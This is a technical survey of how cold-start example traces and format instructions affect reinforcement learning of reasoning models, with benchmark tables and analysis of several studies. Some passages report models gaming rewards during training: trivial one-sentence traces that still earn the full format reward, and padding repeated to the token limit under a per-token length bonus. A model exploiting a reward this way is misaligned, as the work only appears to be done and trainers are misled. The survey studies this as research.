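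Reinforcement learning raised the IF-Eval score only from 71.7 to 72.0, so almost all of the early improvement in following instructions came from the cold start. R1-Zero had been trained only on reasoning tasks, not to act as an assistant. An instruction-tuned model already has assistant training, so its instruction following should improve less from a cold start. Unlike a base model, it may also have a tendency to give shorter answers that further training must overcome. DeepSeek's results therefore don't show whether an instruction-tuned model needs cold-start data, although developers often apply them to such models.

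### Getting the first traces from a prompt

By December 2025, DeepSeek was using "cold start" for something close to a format instruction. The company wanted a model that could run code or search the web while reasoning. It had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argued that the model followed instructions well enough to combine the two if asked for both.

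Their appendix illustrates this with a programming question under three prompts. The first tells the model to reason inside think tags before answering. The second describes the available tools and the format for calling them. The third allows the model to call a Python tool up to 20 times inside the think tags. It also tells the model to call the tool early, keep its reasoning succinct, and leave tools out of the final solution. This third prompt gives much more guidance on how to work than DeepSeek-R1's template does.

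The researchers expected unreliable results, writing that the model was "occasionally able to generate the desired trajectories" and that this gave reinforcement learning a starting point. If 5% of rollouts combine reasoning and tools as intended, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one that does. GRPO can therefore reinforce the pattern even when the prompt rarely works, provided that the pattern helps the model answer correctly.

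DeepSeek also chose tasks on which the model could sometimes succeed, because it would have learned nothing from tasks it always failed. For one set of automatically generated tasks, including trip planning, the researchers kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 simulated environments.

DeepSeek already had training data for reasoning and tool use, and the prompt only had to combine the two skills, so the result doesn't show that a good prompt can replace example traces altogether. DeepSeek didn't report how often the prompt worked, or compare it with training on complete examples of reasoning with tools. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still used supervised fine-tuning on each specialist model before applying GRPO.

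### How developers made cold-start data in 2026

Two technical reports from January 2026 describe very different cold starts. Chaabane and colleagues trained on about 3.1 million samples. The Chinese company Meituan selected 210,000 general reasoning examples for a model with 560 billion parameters, and added separate examples of coding, web search and tool use (*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, 2026).

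| Report | Source of the traces | Amount | What the filters favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Zero, with rewriting by people and a language model | Thousands | Correct answers, readable text, one language |
| Chaabane and colleagues | Long traces for curated questions | 3.1 million samples, used three times | Mostly correct answers, hard problems |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | A large existing collection, plus real and synthetic agent traces | 210,000 general examples, plus agent traces | Variety, and passages the model found hard |

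The difference in size reflects a disagreement about what the supervised stage is for. Chaabane and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve, so they relied on the supervised examples to teach new abilities. They credit the supervised stage with most of their model's improvement in reasoning. The model scored 79.6% on AIME 2025 after that stage and 83.1% after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its GPQA Diamond score by less than a point. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had added 15 points on AIME 2024 after a much smaller cold start. The models and tests differ, but it makes sense that a model already trained on millions of examples would gain less from reinforcement learning.

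*DeepSeek-R1* argues that responses written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may never explore better strategies. The objection is weaker for traces from a model like R1-Zero, which include these steps, but it still applies to any set of examples that all solve problems the same way.

Meituan's researchers tried to avoid that problem by treating the cold start as preparation for exploration. They judged the model mainly on the tasks it would face in reinforcement learning and on how varied human readers found its reasoning, and used benchmark scores only as a reference. This approach suits GRPO, which learns from differences between responses to the same question. A model that has learned one effective routine might score well at first but then produce responses too similar for GRPO to learn much from.

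To choose the 210,000 examples, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. An average over a long trace can obscure a single hard-to-predict step, so they scored each example by its highest average over any 512 consecutive tokens. When adding examples to the set, they favoured those that were hard to predict and unlike the ones already chosen. Models trained on this selection did better on several reasoning benchmarks than models trained on the full collection.

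Some teams required more than a correct final answer to keep a trace. Chaabane and colleagues removed examples with empty reasoning, which can still earn a full format reward, but a generic sentence followed by the right answer would pass their filter. For web search, Meituan required the trace to verify every condition in the question, because a model can guess the answer from only some of them. In tool-use traces, its researchers masked failed calls so that the model wouldn't learn to make them, but left them in the text as context for later steps.

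Chaabane and colleagues kept some incorrect traces, but only for especially hard problems and for work that is difficult to check, such as theorems. They wanted to expose the model to complex reasoning, though in their tests this brought only marginal gains on the hardest problems. They also gave hard problems up to 1.75 times the normal weight and reduced or removed easy ones. DeepSeek had deliberately included easy sums, so a model trained on the Falcon recipe may get less practice at knowing when to stop.

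Some developers choose cold-start examples to address weaknesses in the model they are training. For *iCoder-27B* (2026), an AI agent made many of the development decisions within limits set by people. The cold start covered only tasks on which the base model had no verified success. For these tasks, the agent selected a stronger teacher model's solutions that had passed the tests. This should produce a small dataset aimed at the tasks where GRPO would otherwise get no signal. By contrast, when DeepSeek built one of its training sets, it dropped tasks its model couldn't solve.

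Reinforcement learning has also become a common source of cold-start data. As with R1-Zero, one model finds reasoning through rewards, and another is then trained to imitate it. Meituan added search traces from later reinforcement learning to its supervised set. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful traces from preliminary runs, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes using expert models trained with reinforcement learning to improve its supervised data.

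Developers have also moved example traces into earlier training stages, where they are not labeled "cold-start data". The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, went straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning came afterwards, to repair weaknesses such as unfamiliar tool formats. The model had no separate cold start, but its mid-training data, about 1.9 trillion tokens, already included plenty of the material one would contain, including reasoning, instruction following and examples of agents at work, laid out in the model's chat format.

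After this early exposure, reinforcement learning was still difficult for at least one model in the family. When the developers applied their mathematics training to a late mid-training version of the smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters, its token choices lost almost all variety. They had to alternate between mathematics and coding to keep it learning.

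## What happens when an instruction-tuned model is only told to reason?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew longer throughout training without any examples to imitate, but the model was trained from a base model. Several teams have since tried similar training on instruction-tuned models. Accuracy usually rose, but the traces often stayed short, and in one experiment they shrank to a single generic sentence. Most of these teams used models that process images as well as text, and few compared runs that differed only in the cold start, so other differences may explain some of the results.

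### Skywork AI's comparison

The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* compares a format instruction directly with cold-start data. Skywork AI built its final model, Skywork-R1V3, from InternVL-38B, which answers questions about images.

The researchers built the cold-start set from about 20,000 physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics questions at Chinese high school level. An earlier model, Skywork-R1V2, wrote a trace for each question, and they kept the roughly 12,000 that reached the correct answer. They also used a reward model and OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove rambling traces. For reinforcement learning, they used 15,000 school mathematics questions with images. They limited responses to 4,096 tokens at first and 8,192 later, which left plenty of room for long traces.

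With the instruction alone, the traces didn't lengthen as the reward rose. The model had no sustained "aha moments", the researchers' term for points where a model stops and reconsiders its work. Training also collapsed in its later stages. After the cold start, the traces grew steadily longer, and the rewards rose significantly in both training and evaluation.

This evidence is limited because Skywork AI plotted response length during training but gave no table comparing the two methods' accuracy, so it is unclear how much skipping the cold start hurts accuracy. It published scores only for the successful method. The cold-started model scored 68.1% on MMMU, a broad test of questions with images, and reinforcement learning raised this to 74.5%. The caption for the length plot also describes a comparison of "two base models", so the two runs may have differed in more than the cold start.

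The learning rate may also have contributed to the collapse. In a separate experiment, Skywork's researchers found that a rate of 0.00001 sped up early progress but could make training collapse later. They used that rate for their main model. If they also used it for the instruction-only run, the lack of example traces may not fully explain the collapse.

Skywork-R1V3 learned more than reasoning from the example traces. It also learned to write that it couldn't see the image. R1V2, which Skywork AI had built by joining an image encoder to a text-only reasoning model, sometimes wrote this and then reasoned about the image correctly anyway. Skywork-R1V3 wrote it on 47 of 900 MMMU questions and got 51.1% of them right, compared with 77.3% of the rest, though those 47 questions may have been harder.

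### Higher accuracy with an empty trace

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment on the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B. The training questions were about the number, position and relative distance of objects in computer-generated scenes. Each response earned one point for a correct answer and another for correct tags. The researchers sampled eight responses per question, with a limit of 700 tokens each in the main run. They tested the models on CV-Bench, a set of 2,638 questions of the same kinds about images from standard datasets.

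Training raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 55.64% to 66.03%. Its responses became much shorter early in training and stayed short. When the researchers asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the trained model wrote that it would "measure the distance from the camera to each object", closed its tags, and answered "box". The trace contains no distances or comparison, and the same sentence would fit any question about which object is closer to the camera.

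The base model behaved differently. At first it tended to write HTML code, so its responses got shorter as reinforcement learning removed this habit. They then lengthened as accuracy rose, and the model began to reconsider its answers with phrases such as "But wait! I can think of something else." Even so, it finished with a lower score than the instruction-tuned model:

| CV-Bench questions | Instruction-tuned, before and after | Base, before and after |
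|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.43 → 69.54 | 54.69 → 59.64 |
| Spatial relation | 68.92 → 61.84 | 22.46 → 66.76 |
| Depth | 58.66 → 66.50 | 0.16 → 54.16 |
| Distance | 51.66 → 65.50 | 31.66 → 56.66 |
| All | 55.64 → 66.03 | 31.38 → 59.47 |

The base model gained 28 points overall, but part of this gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer. On the depth questions, where the model picks the closer of two objects, it scored almost zero before training and 54% after, only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The instruction-tuned model could already give usable answers, so its 10-point gain is easier to interpret. Most of that gain came from counting, and its score on spatial relations fell by 7 points.

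Zhou and colleagues also report that the instruction-tuned model did better when they prompted it for an answer alone. To find out where the improvement came from, they froze parts of the model so that training couldn't change them. Freezing either the part that processes images or the part that processes language led to larger gains than training the whole model, and the traces stayed short and generic in each case. With the language part frozen, the gain had to come from better image processing, which makes sense because questions like these depend heavily on seeing the scene correctly.

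The researchers then tried to lengthen the model's reasoning by adding 0.001 to the reward for every token it wrote. Responses grew substantially, but accuracy stayed about the same. In one response about the position of a giraffe, the model wrote that the giraffe was not above the person, then that it was not below the person, and repeated similar statements until it reached the token limit.

GRPO can magnify even a bonus of 0.001 per token, as it does a small format reward. Suppose all eight responses are correct and correctly tagged, and four of them have 100 tokens while the others have 200. Their rewards are 2.1 and 2.2, which gives the longer responses an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. The advantages would be the same size if half the responses had been right and half wrong. If the model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, and tags every response correctly,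 the length bonus alone therefore determines the advantages.

Other projects that started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL had mixed results. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, responses got shorter in R1-V and open-r1-multimodal, and neither project had an aha moment, but a third, R1-Multimodal-Journey, did. The researchers warn that their failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work.

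### A cold start that lowered accuracy first

In *Vision-R1*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) worked with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the instruction-tuned models that Lau and colleagues later used. They trained Vision-R1-Zero with a DeepSeek-style template, equal rewards for format and accuracy, and about 10,000 mathematics problems with images. They then built a second version, Vision-R1, which first learned from example traces.

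The researchers wanted DeepSeek-R1 to write those traces, but it reads only text, so a larger Qwen model first described each image and drafted some reasoning about the question. The Qwen model then used the draft to write a fuller description with the details needed for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from this description, and the researchers paired its trace with the original image. They removed wrong answers and inconsistent traces, which left 200,000 examples. "Wait" occurs nearly 586,000 times in the set, or about three times per trace.

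The table compares the versions on three mathematics benchmarks. The token counts are averages over the 10,000 training problems, and the limits apply to responses during reinforcement learning:

| Version | Example traces | Token limit | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | No | No RL | n/a | 49.6 |
| Vision-R1-Zero | No | 4,000 | 1,285 | 50.7 |
| Cold start only | Yes | No RL | 3,566 | 44.5 |
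| Vision-R1-Long | Yes | 16,000 | 3,107 | 47.7 |
| Vision-R1 | Yes | 4,000, then 8,000 | 2,057 | 55.4 |

The cold start made responses nearly three times as long as Vision-R1-Zero's, but it lowered accuracy to 5 points below the untrained model's. Reinforcement learning with a high token limit recovered only part of that loss, and the resulting model, Vision-R1-Long, did worse than Vision-R1-Zero, which had no cold-start examples. Huang and colleagues found that the cold-started model reasoned too long on some problems and that its correct traces tended to be shorter. They therefore limited responses to 4,000 tokens for the first 100 steps and 8,000 for the next 100. With this schedule, the cold-started model beat Vision-R1-Zero by 4.7 points.

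The schedule alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers applied it without a cold start, the average was 51.8%. They also fine-tuned a model on the cold-start questions and answers with the traces removed, and it reached only 39.8% after reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore came from the traces, not from extra training on the questions.

That benefit was uneven across benchmarks. Vision-R1 scored 40.2% on MM-Math, compared with 28.8% for Vision-R1-Zero, and this gap accounts for about four fifths of the difference in their average scores. On MathVerse the two were nearly tied, at 52.4% and 52.6%. Their rewards also differed. Vision-R1 received a point only when both the format and the answer were correct, while Vision-R1-Zero could receive credit for either.

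Vision-R1-Zero failed differently from the model that Zhou and colleagues trained. Its responses averaged more than a thousand tokens, and with longer training it learned to reason at greater length on hard problems, but the extra reasoning didn't significantly improve its performance. Huang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to produce complex reasoning with reinforcement learning alone when data and computing power are limited, though they don't say whether a larger run would do better.

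### Short traces that still helped with corrections

A cold start made less difference in an experiment on drawing charts. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write Python code that reproduces a chart it is shown. A program runs the code and returns the resulting picture or error message to the model, which then gets a second attempt. For both attempts, the prompt includes an instruction to reason inside think tags before writing the code.

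The cold start had two stages. The model learned first from 160,000 pairs of charts and code, then from 7,000 examples in which a much larger Qwen model had improved a chart on its second attempt. Reinforcement learning also had two stages. The first rewarded better corrections to a given first attempt, and the second trained both attempts together.

To see how much the cold start mattered, Tang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning without one or both of these stages. They scored each chart from 0 to 100 on how well its type, text, colours and layout matched the original. The last column shows how much the second attempt improved charts that had already run successfully the first time:

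| Cold start | First attempt | Second attempt | Improvement on working charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 84.9 | 0.53 |
| Chart and code pairs only | 82.3 | 84.8 | 0.02 |
| Pairs, then corrections | 83.7 | 86.0 | 0.55 |

Without the cold start, the model scored 1.1 points lower on its second attempt but still learned to correct itself. Before reinforcement learning, the untrained model scored 56.2 on its first attempt, compared with 75.2 after both cold-start stages, so reinforcement learning closed nearly all of a 19-point gap. The reward varies with how closely the chart matches, so a model that starts badly can still get useful feedback from partial success.

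The model whose cold start used only pairs of charts and code did no better than the one with no cold start, and it barely learned to correct charts that already worked. Its cold-start examples contained no second attempts. After training on them, but before reinforcement learning, the model repeated its first answer 81.5% of the time when asked to revise. Cold-start data can therefore suppress a behaviour that the examples leave out.

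Without a cold start, the model's traces were very short and abstract. After both stages, the cold-started model described how its chart differed from the original and listed the changes it planned to make. Tang and colleagues think this detail helped it perform better. But during the first stage of reinforcement learning, its traces grew from about 200 tokens to 600, then fell below 100. At the peak, it listed roughly 30 changes per chart, and it gradually dropped the incorrect ones until it listed about four. A short trace can therefore be a sign that the model has stopped suggesting incorrect changes.

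### Restating the request

The evidence from text models comes from a different kind of task, in which requests have several conditions and some apply only in certain cases. A prompt might ask for a summary of an article in under 50 words, in French if the article is about politics and in English otherwise. In a useful trace, the model would work out what the article is about and choose the language. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models tended to restate the request and then answer, which the researchers call "superficial" reasoning.

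Their clearest examples come from models before any reinforcement learning. Asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason before answering lowered its average score on seven benchmarks from 72.58 to 68.28. The average fell by nearly 12 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and by 11 for Ministral-8B-Instruct. On one of the benchmarks, the 7B Qwen model's reasoning averaged only 80 tokens.

The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on an equal mix of such requests and mathematics problems. The format reward was +1 or −1. For the requests, the accuracy reward was +2 if the response met every condition that applied, −2 if it met none, and otherwise the fraction it met. Python code checked conditions such as word counts, and a language model checked ones such as tone.

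They tested two additions to this training. For the first, the model answers each prompt a second time with its reasoning left empty, and training skips the prompt if the reasoned responses all score worse than the unreasoned ones. For the second, the model also imitates expert responses, with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, during reinforcement learning. These are the averages for the 7B model:

| Training | Average of seven benchmarks |
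|---|---|
| None, answers directly | 72.58 |
| None, reasons first | 68.28 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 67.87 |
| With the comparison to empty reasoning | 71.15 |
| With imitation | 72.05 |
| With both | 73.44 |

Reinforcement learning alone left the model scoring slightly lower than before and almost 5 points below its score when answering directly. Each addition helped, and together they raised its score to less than a point above direct answering. On the benchmark where its reasoning had averaged 80 tokens, the average rose to 299 and the score rose from 72.0 to 77.4. The smallest model finished almost 12 points above its direct answers, while Ministral ended about where it had started.

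Qin and colleagues' filter keeps all the responses to a prompt as long as the best response with reasoning scores at least as well as the worst one with empty reasoning. A prompt could pass even if reasoning made most of its answers worse, so the filter does not guarantee, as they believe, that every trace they keep improves the answer. It does remove the clearest failures, which may be enough to explain the 3-point gain.

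The other addition in effect uses cold-start data at a different stage, because the model imitates example traces during reinforcement learning instead of beforehand. Part of the remedy for a model that reasons superficially when told to reason is therefore to train it on examples of reasoning.

The training task also seems to matter. When the researchers trained the same model only on mathematics problems, with neither addition, its average on these instruction-following benchmarks rose from 68.28 to 72.12. They suggest that mathematics forces a model to work in steps, while an ordinary request can be answered immediately. Reinforcement learning without examples may therefore work better when the training questions are hard to answer without reasoning.

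### A format the model has never used

Most instruction-tuned models can put text between two tags when a prompt asks for it. *InftyThink+* (February 2026) studies a more demanding format, in which the model reasons for a while, writes a summary, and starts again with only the question and the summary in its context. It repeats this until it answers. The format is meant to let the model reason for a long time without processing an ever-growing text.

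The model has to follow this pattern several times in a row, using tags that the researchers added to its vocabulary. If it formatted each round correctly 90% of the time, only 59% of five-round attempts would be free of formatting errors. The researchers list their reliance on a cold start to teach this pattern as a limitation of the method. One of their starting models had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and the other was a base model, so neither was an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

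The reward for reinforcement learning has no separate term for the format. It multiplies correctness, which is 1 or 0, by an efficiency score:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \times \left(1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{5}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of rounds, with a maximum of 5. A correct answer in one round earns 1, in three rounds 0.84, and in five rounds 0.36. Breaking the format ends an attempt immediately, usually without a correct final answer, so the attempt usually earns nothing. This makes a separate format reward largely redundant, as long as the model follows the format often enough to finish some attempts. A model without the cold start could earn zero on every attempt, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. A format reward might help in that case.

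Experiments in *InftyThink+* support the researchers' view that the cold start taught the model little beyond the format. When the researchers replaced the cold-started model's summaries with ones from another model, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%. The model's own summaries worked better than the other model's only after it had practised using them to reach correct answers.

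DeepSeek-V3.2's prompt for combining reasoning with tools only had to work occasionally, but a format with many steps and unfamiliar tags gives a model more chances to fail.

### Telling the failures apart

Researchers often describe all these problems as a failure to reason, but they affect accuracy differently and need different remedies:

| Failure | Where it appeared | Effect on performance |
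|---|---|---|
| Traces don't lengthen | Skywork AI's instruction-only run | Lower reward than with a cold start |
| Traces become trivial | Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy rose by 10 points |
| Traces restate the request | Qin and colleagues | Lower scores than direct answers |
| Broken format | A risk in *InftyThink+* without a cold start | Unfinished attempts earn nothing |
| Training collapses | Skywork AI's instruction-only run, late in training | Earlier progress is lost |

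A broken format is the easiest failure to detect, because a program can check for it and the reward drops immediately. Collapse is also easy to see in the training curves, but it isn't limited to models without example traces. The smallest K2-Horizon model had a similar problem despite its earlier training on reasoning.

A lack of growth in response length is harder to interpret, because accuracy can improve without it. Lau and colleagues raised accuracy by 6 to 19 points with almost no change in length, and the cold-started model in *MM-ReCoder* kept improving while its traces shrank. Flat length is a problem mainly when questions need more working than the model writes. Studies that directly measured the benefit of example traces found gains ranging from about 1 point for charts to nearly 5 for mathematics with images, though the larger gain also depended on limiting response length.

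Trivial traces are the easiest to miss because they receive the full format reward, and accuracy may rise at the same time. The training curves can then look like those of a model that has learned to answer concisely. Zhou and colleagues could tell the difference only by reading the model's outputs.

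## Why does the instruction fail to lengthen reasoning?

A format instruction can fail because the model almost never writes careful reasoning, so reinforcement learning rarely has any to reward, or because careful reasoning doesn't raise the score. Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds, and they disagree mostly about why careful reasoning is rare.

### The suppressed-token hypothesis

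After its instruction-only run failed, Skywork AI suggested in the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* that instruction tuning may suppress words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. A model that has just written 53 might write "Wait" and then notice the overlap between the multiples of 3 and of 5. If instruction tuning has made the word very unlikely, the model stops at 53. Cold-start traces would then help by making such words common again. Skywork AI offered this only as a possibility and did not report how often its model wrote these words before and after instruction tuning.

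A rare behaviour may not appear in any of the rollouts in a group. If it appears in each rollout with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 16 contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic value of *p*, reporting that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its own reasoning in about 0.6% of its responses to the MATH test. The rate rose to 18.6% when the researchers gave it the start of a reasoning model's trace, ending just before that model wrote "wait".

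The table applies the formula to both rates and to two much lower, hypothetical ones. The last column assumes a short run of 100 steps with 32 questions each, or 3,200 groups:

| Chance per rollout | Chance in a group of 16 | Expected groups that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 18.6% | 96% | 3,081 |
| 0.6% | 9.2% | 294 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 5 |
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 0.5 |

At the lowest rate, the model would probably finish the run without producing a single example.

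The behaviour also has to improve the score. Suppose responses with a check are correct with probability *a*, and responses without one with probability *b*. GRPO's overall push towards checking is then proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(a-b)$$

if we ignore the division by the standard deviation. For the same benefit, the push at 0.6% is about 25 times weaker than at 18.6%.

The 0.6% came from a base model, so reflection can be rare even before instruction tuning. Base models may still be able to reflect. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model that answered a puzzle incorrectly. When given the faulty reasoning followed by "Wait,", the model wrote "I think I got it wrong."

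### Does a model need the word "wait"?

If instruction tuning suppresses these words, base models should write them more often than the instruction-tuned models built from them. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports mixed evidence for this. The base model Qwen2.5-32B never wrote "wait" in 424,454 tokens, so later training had nothing to suppress. The OLMo 2 counts fit the hypothesis better. The 7-billion-parameter base model wrote "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the models trained from it never used the word.

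Reinforcement learning rarely added the word. The researchers examined 18 zero RL runs from base models that lacked it. Accuracy on MATH rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. The researchers also tested eight checkpoints of instruction-tuned models trained with reinforcement learning, and the word was nearly absent from all of them.

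Skywork AI had interpreted the success of zero RL as a sign that models mainly need access to words like "Wait". Most of these runs succeeded without "Wait", and the researchers found no sign that "hmm" or "hold on" had replaced it. But a model can check its work without any such word, so these counts may miss some reflection.

A model trained to write "Wait" can stop using it during reinforcement learning. The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait". It then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write the word once in about 3 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, while the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, which would favour shorter ones, but the word also nearly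 disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a much higher limit.

GRPO itself may cause some of the loss. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that standard GRPO suppresses exploratory words that the model samples at low probability, including "wait", "however" and "perhaps". A model could therefore still produce these words after instruction tuning and lose them during reinforcement learning.

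The training recipe also matters. The developers of Olmo 3 applied reinforcement learning to a base model that already wrote "wait" about 5 times per 1,000 tokens, and the rate rose to nearly 13. *Inherited, Not Invented* trained the same base with its own version of GRPO, and the rate fell slightly. The choice of training questions can also affect whether such words become more or less common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used words such as "recheck" more often late in training on a single problem. When trained on about 1,200 problems, it used them slightly less often and its responses got shorter.

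### Blocking the words in a finished model

Skywork AI also tested its finished model with "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" blocked, so that it had to choose other tokens. In a separate test, it removed the opening think tag, and the model answered without a trace. These are the results on MMMU:

| How the model answered | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 1,272 | 76.0% |
| With the words blocked | 1,040 | 74.1% |
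| Without a trace | 263 | 68.9% |

Blocking the words lowered the score by 1.9 points, or about 17 of the 900 questions, while removing the trace lowered it by 7.1 points. The finished model evidently relied much more on having a trace than on these particular words.

This result doesn't refute the suppressed-token hypothesis, which is about how a model learns to reason. Skywork's model could use these words throughout its cold start and reinforcement learning. It may have learned to check its work during that training, then started its checks with words such as "But" once "Wait" was blocked. A better test would be to block the words from the start of reinforcement learning and see whether long traces still develop.

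### Uncertainty at the turning points

Skywork AI argued that a word like "Wait" is a sign of real reasoning only if the model is uncertain at that point. It measured the uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model has written 53 and now gives "Wait" a probability of 97% and three other tokens 1% each. The entropy is 0.17, compared with 1.39 if it gave all four tokens 25%. In the first case the model almost always writes "Wait", while in the second it could continue in several directions.

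Skywork AI calculated entropy at the points where its model began a stretch of reasoning with such words. Checkpoints with higher entropy there tended to score better on MMMU, a correlation the company describes as strong. It interprets low entropy as a sign that the model is copying the style of reasoning, and it used entropy to choose which checkpoints to keep.

The correlation may have a simpler explanation, because a model can lose both accuracy and variety when training collapses. Entropy may then just indicate which checkpoints are healthy. Higher entropy isn't always better, either. When Skywork AI trained on harder problems at a high learning rate, overall entropy rose sharply as the model lost what it had learned. The measure also requires a model that writes these words, so it can't explain why an instruction-tuned model doesn't write them.

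### Examples that leave out the checking

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the failure to the answers that models learn to imitate, because people often leave reflection and checking out of them. DeepSeek's main evidence is R1-Zero.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tests the idea more directly. The researchers gave a base model 0, 100 or 500 steps of conventional supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, then used GPT-4o to label its reasoning on olympiad problems. With 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model's verification, backtracking and listing of cases peaked at lower levels than with none. With 500 steps, verification and listing of cases declined significantly late in training. The harm from fine-tuning therefore lasted into reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues saw something similar with charts, where their model learned to repeat its first answer from examples that contained no second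 attempts.

Olmo 3 provides even clearer evidence. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur et al., 2026) compared its Think and Instruct versions after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. Self-correction appeared in 34.5% of Think's responses and 1.0% of Instruct's. Instruct had started from a version of Think, so training it to answer directly seems to have removed nearly all of its visible self-correction.

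That result supports Skywork's hypothesis as well as DeepSeek's. If the supervised examples end immediately after an answer, the model becomes less likely to write "Wait" there, and less likely to check the answer. The remaining disagreement is whether words like "Wait" cause the checking or are just a common way to begin it.

### Reinforcement learning settles on one style

Reinforcement learning may reduce the number of styles a model can write in from several to one. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Echo Chamber* by training small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The data included three sets of solved mathematics problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct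 answers.

With each mixture of data, the model quickly began writing nearly all its solutions in one style, usually the most accurate one, even if it wasn't the most common. One 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's. It switched to TinyGSM's style within one pass through the training questions.

When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's style instead, even though TinyGSM's style was more accurate at the start of reinforcement learning. The model finished with lower accuracy than before. The preferred style also depended on model size. When trained on all three sets, a model with 1 billion parameters came to favour ordinary language, while the smaller model favoured TinyGSM's code.

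None of these models had been through a separate instruction-tuning stage, and the styles differ in more than how carefully they reason. But the run that settled on the less accurate style suggests how format instructions could fail. An instruction-tuned model strongly tends to answer briefly, and reinforcement learning might strengthen that tendency even if longer reasoning would be more accurate.

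By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning in its pretraining data, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The sudden rise in "wait" during reinforcement learning could therefore be a style from pretraining becoming more common.

### How the first words steer a response

The style of a whole response can depend on its first two tokens. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the opening of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. When Olmo 3 had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

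Over 300 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the probability of the effective opening rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo 3 and from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. After the first two tokens, the trained and untrained models predicted largely the same next tokens. When the researchers supplied the opening throughout training, accuracy started high and GRPO added little.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and retrained the model. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH, compared with 2.4% without the edit, and worked about as well as "Okay".

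In one experiment, researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, while "Think step by step" gave 15%. An instruction to reason can therefore work because similar words came before reasoning in the training data, whatever the words mean. By the same logic, think tags may do little for a model that hasn't learned to associate them with careful work.

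The opening words might also explain why some reasoning traces are trivial. Zhou and colleagues published a trivial trace that starts with "To determine which object is closer to the camera". Only 5% of Olmo 3's responses that began with "To" contained a phrase about checking, compared with 97% of those that began with its effective "Okay" opening. A single trace from a different model is weak evidence, but supplying another opening inside the tags would be an easy test.

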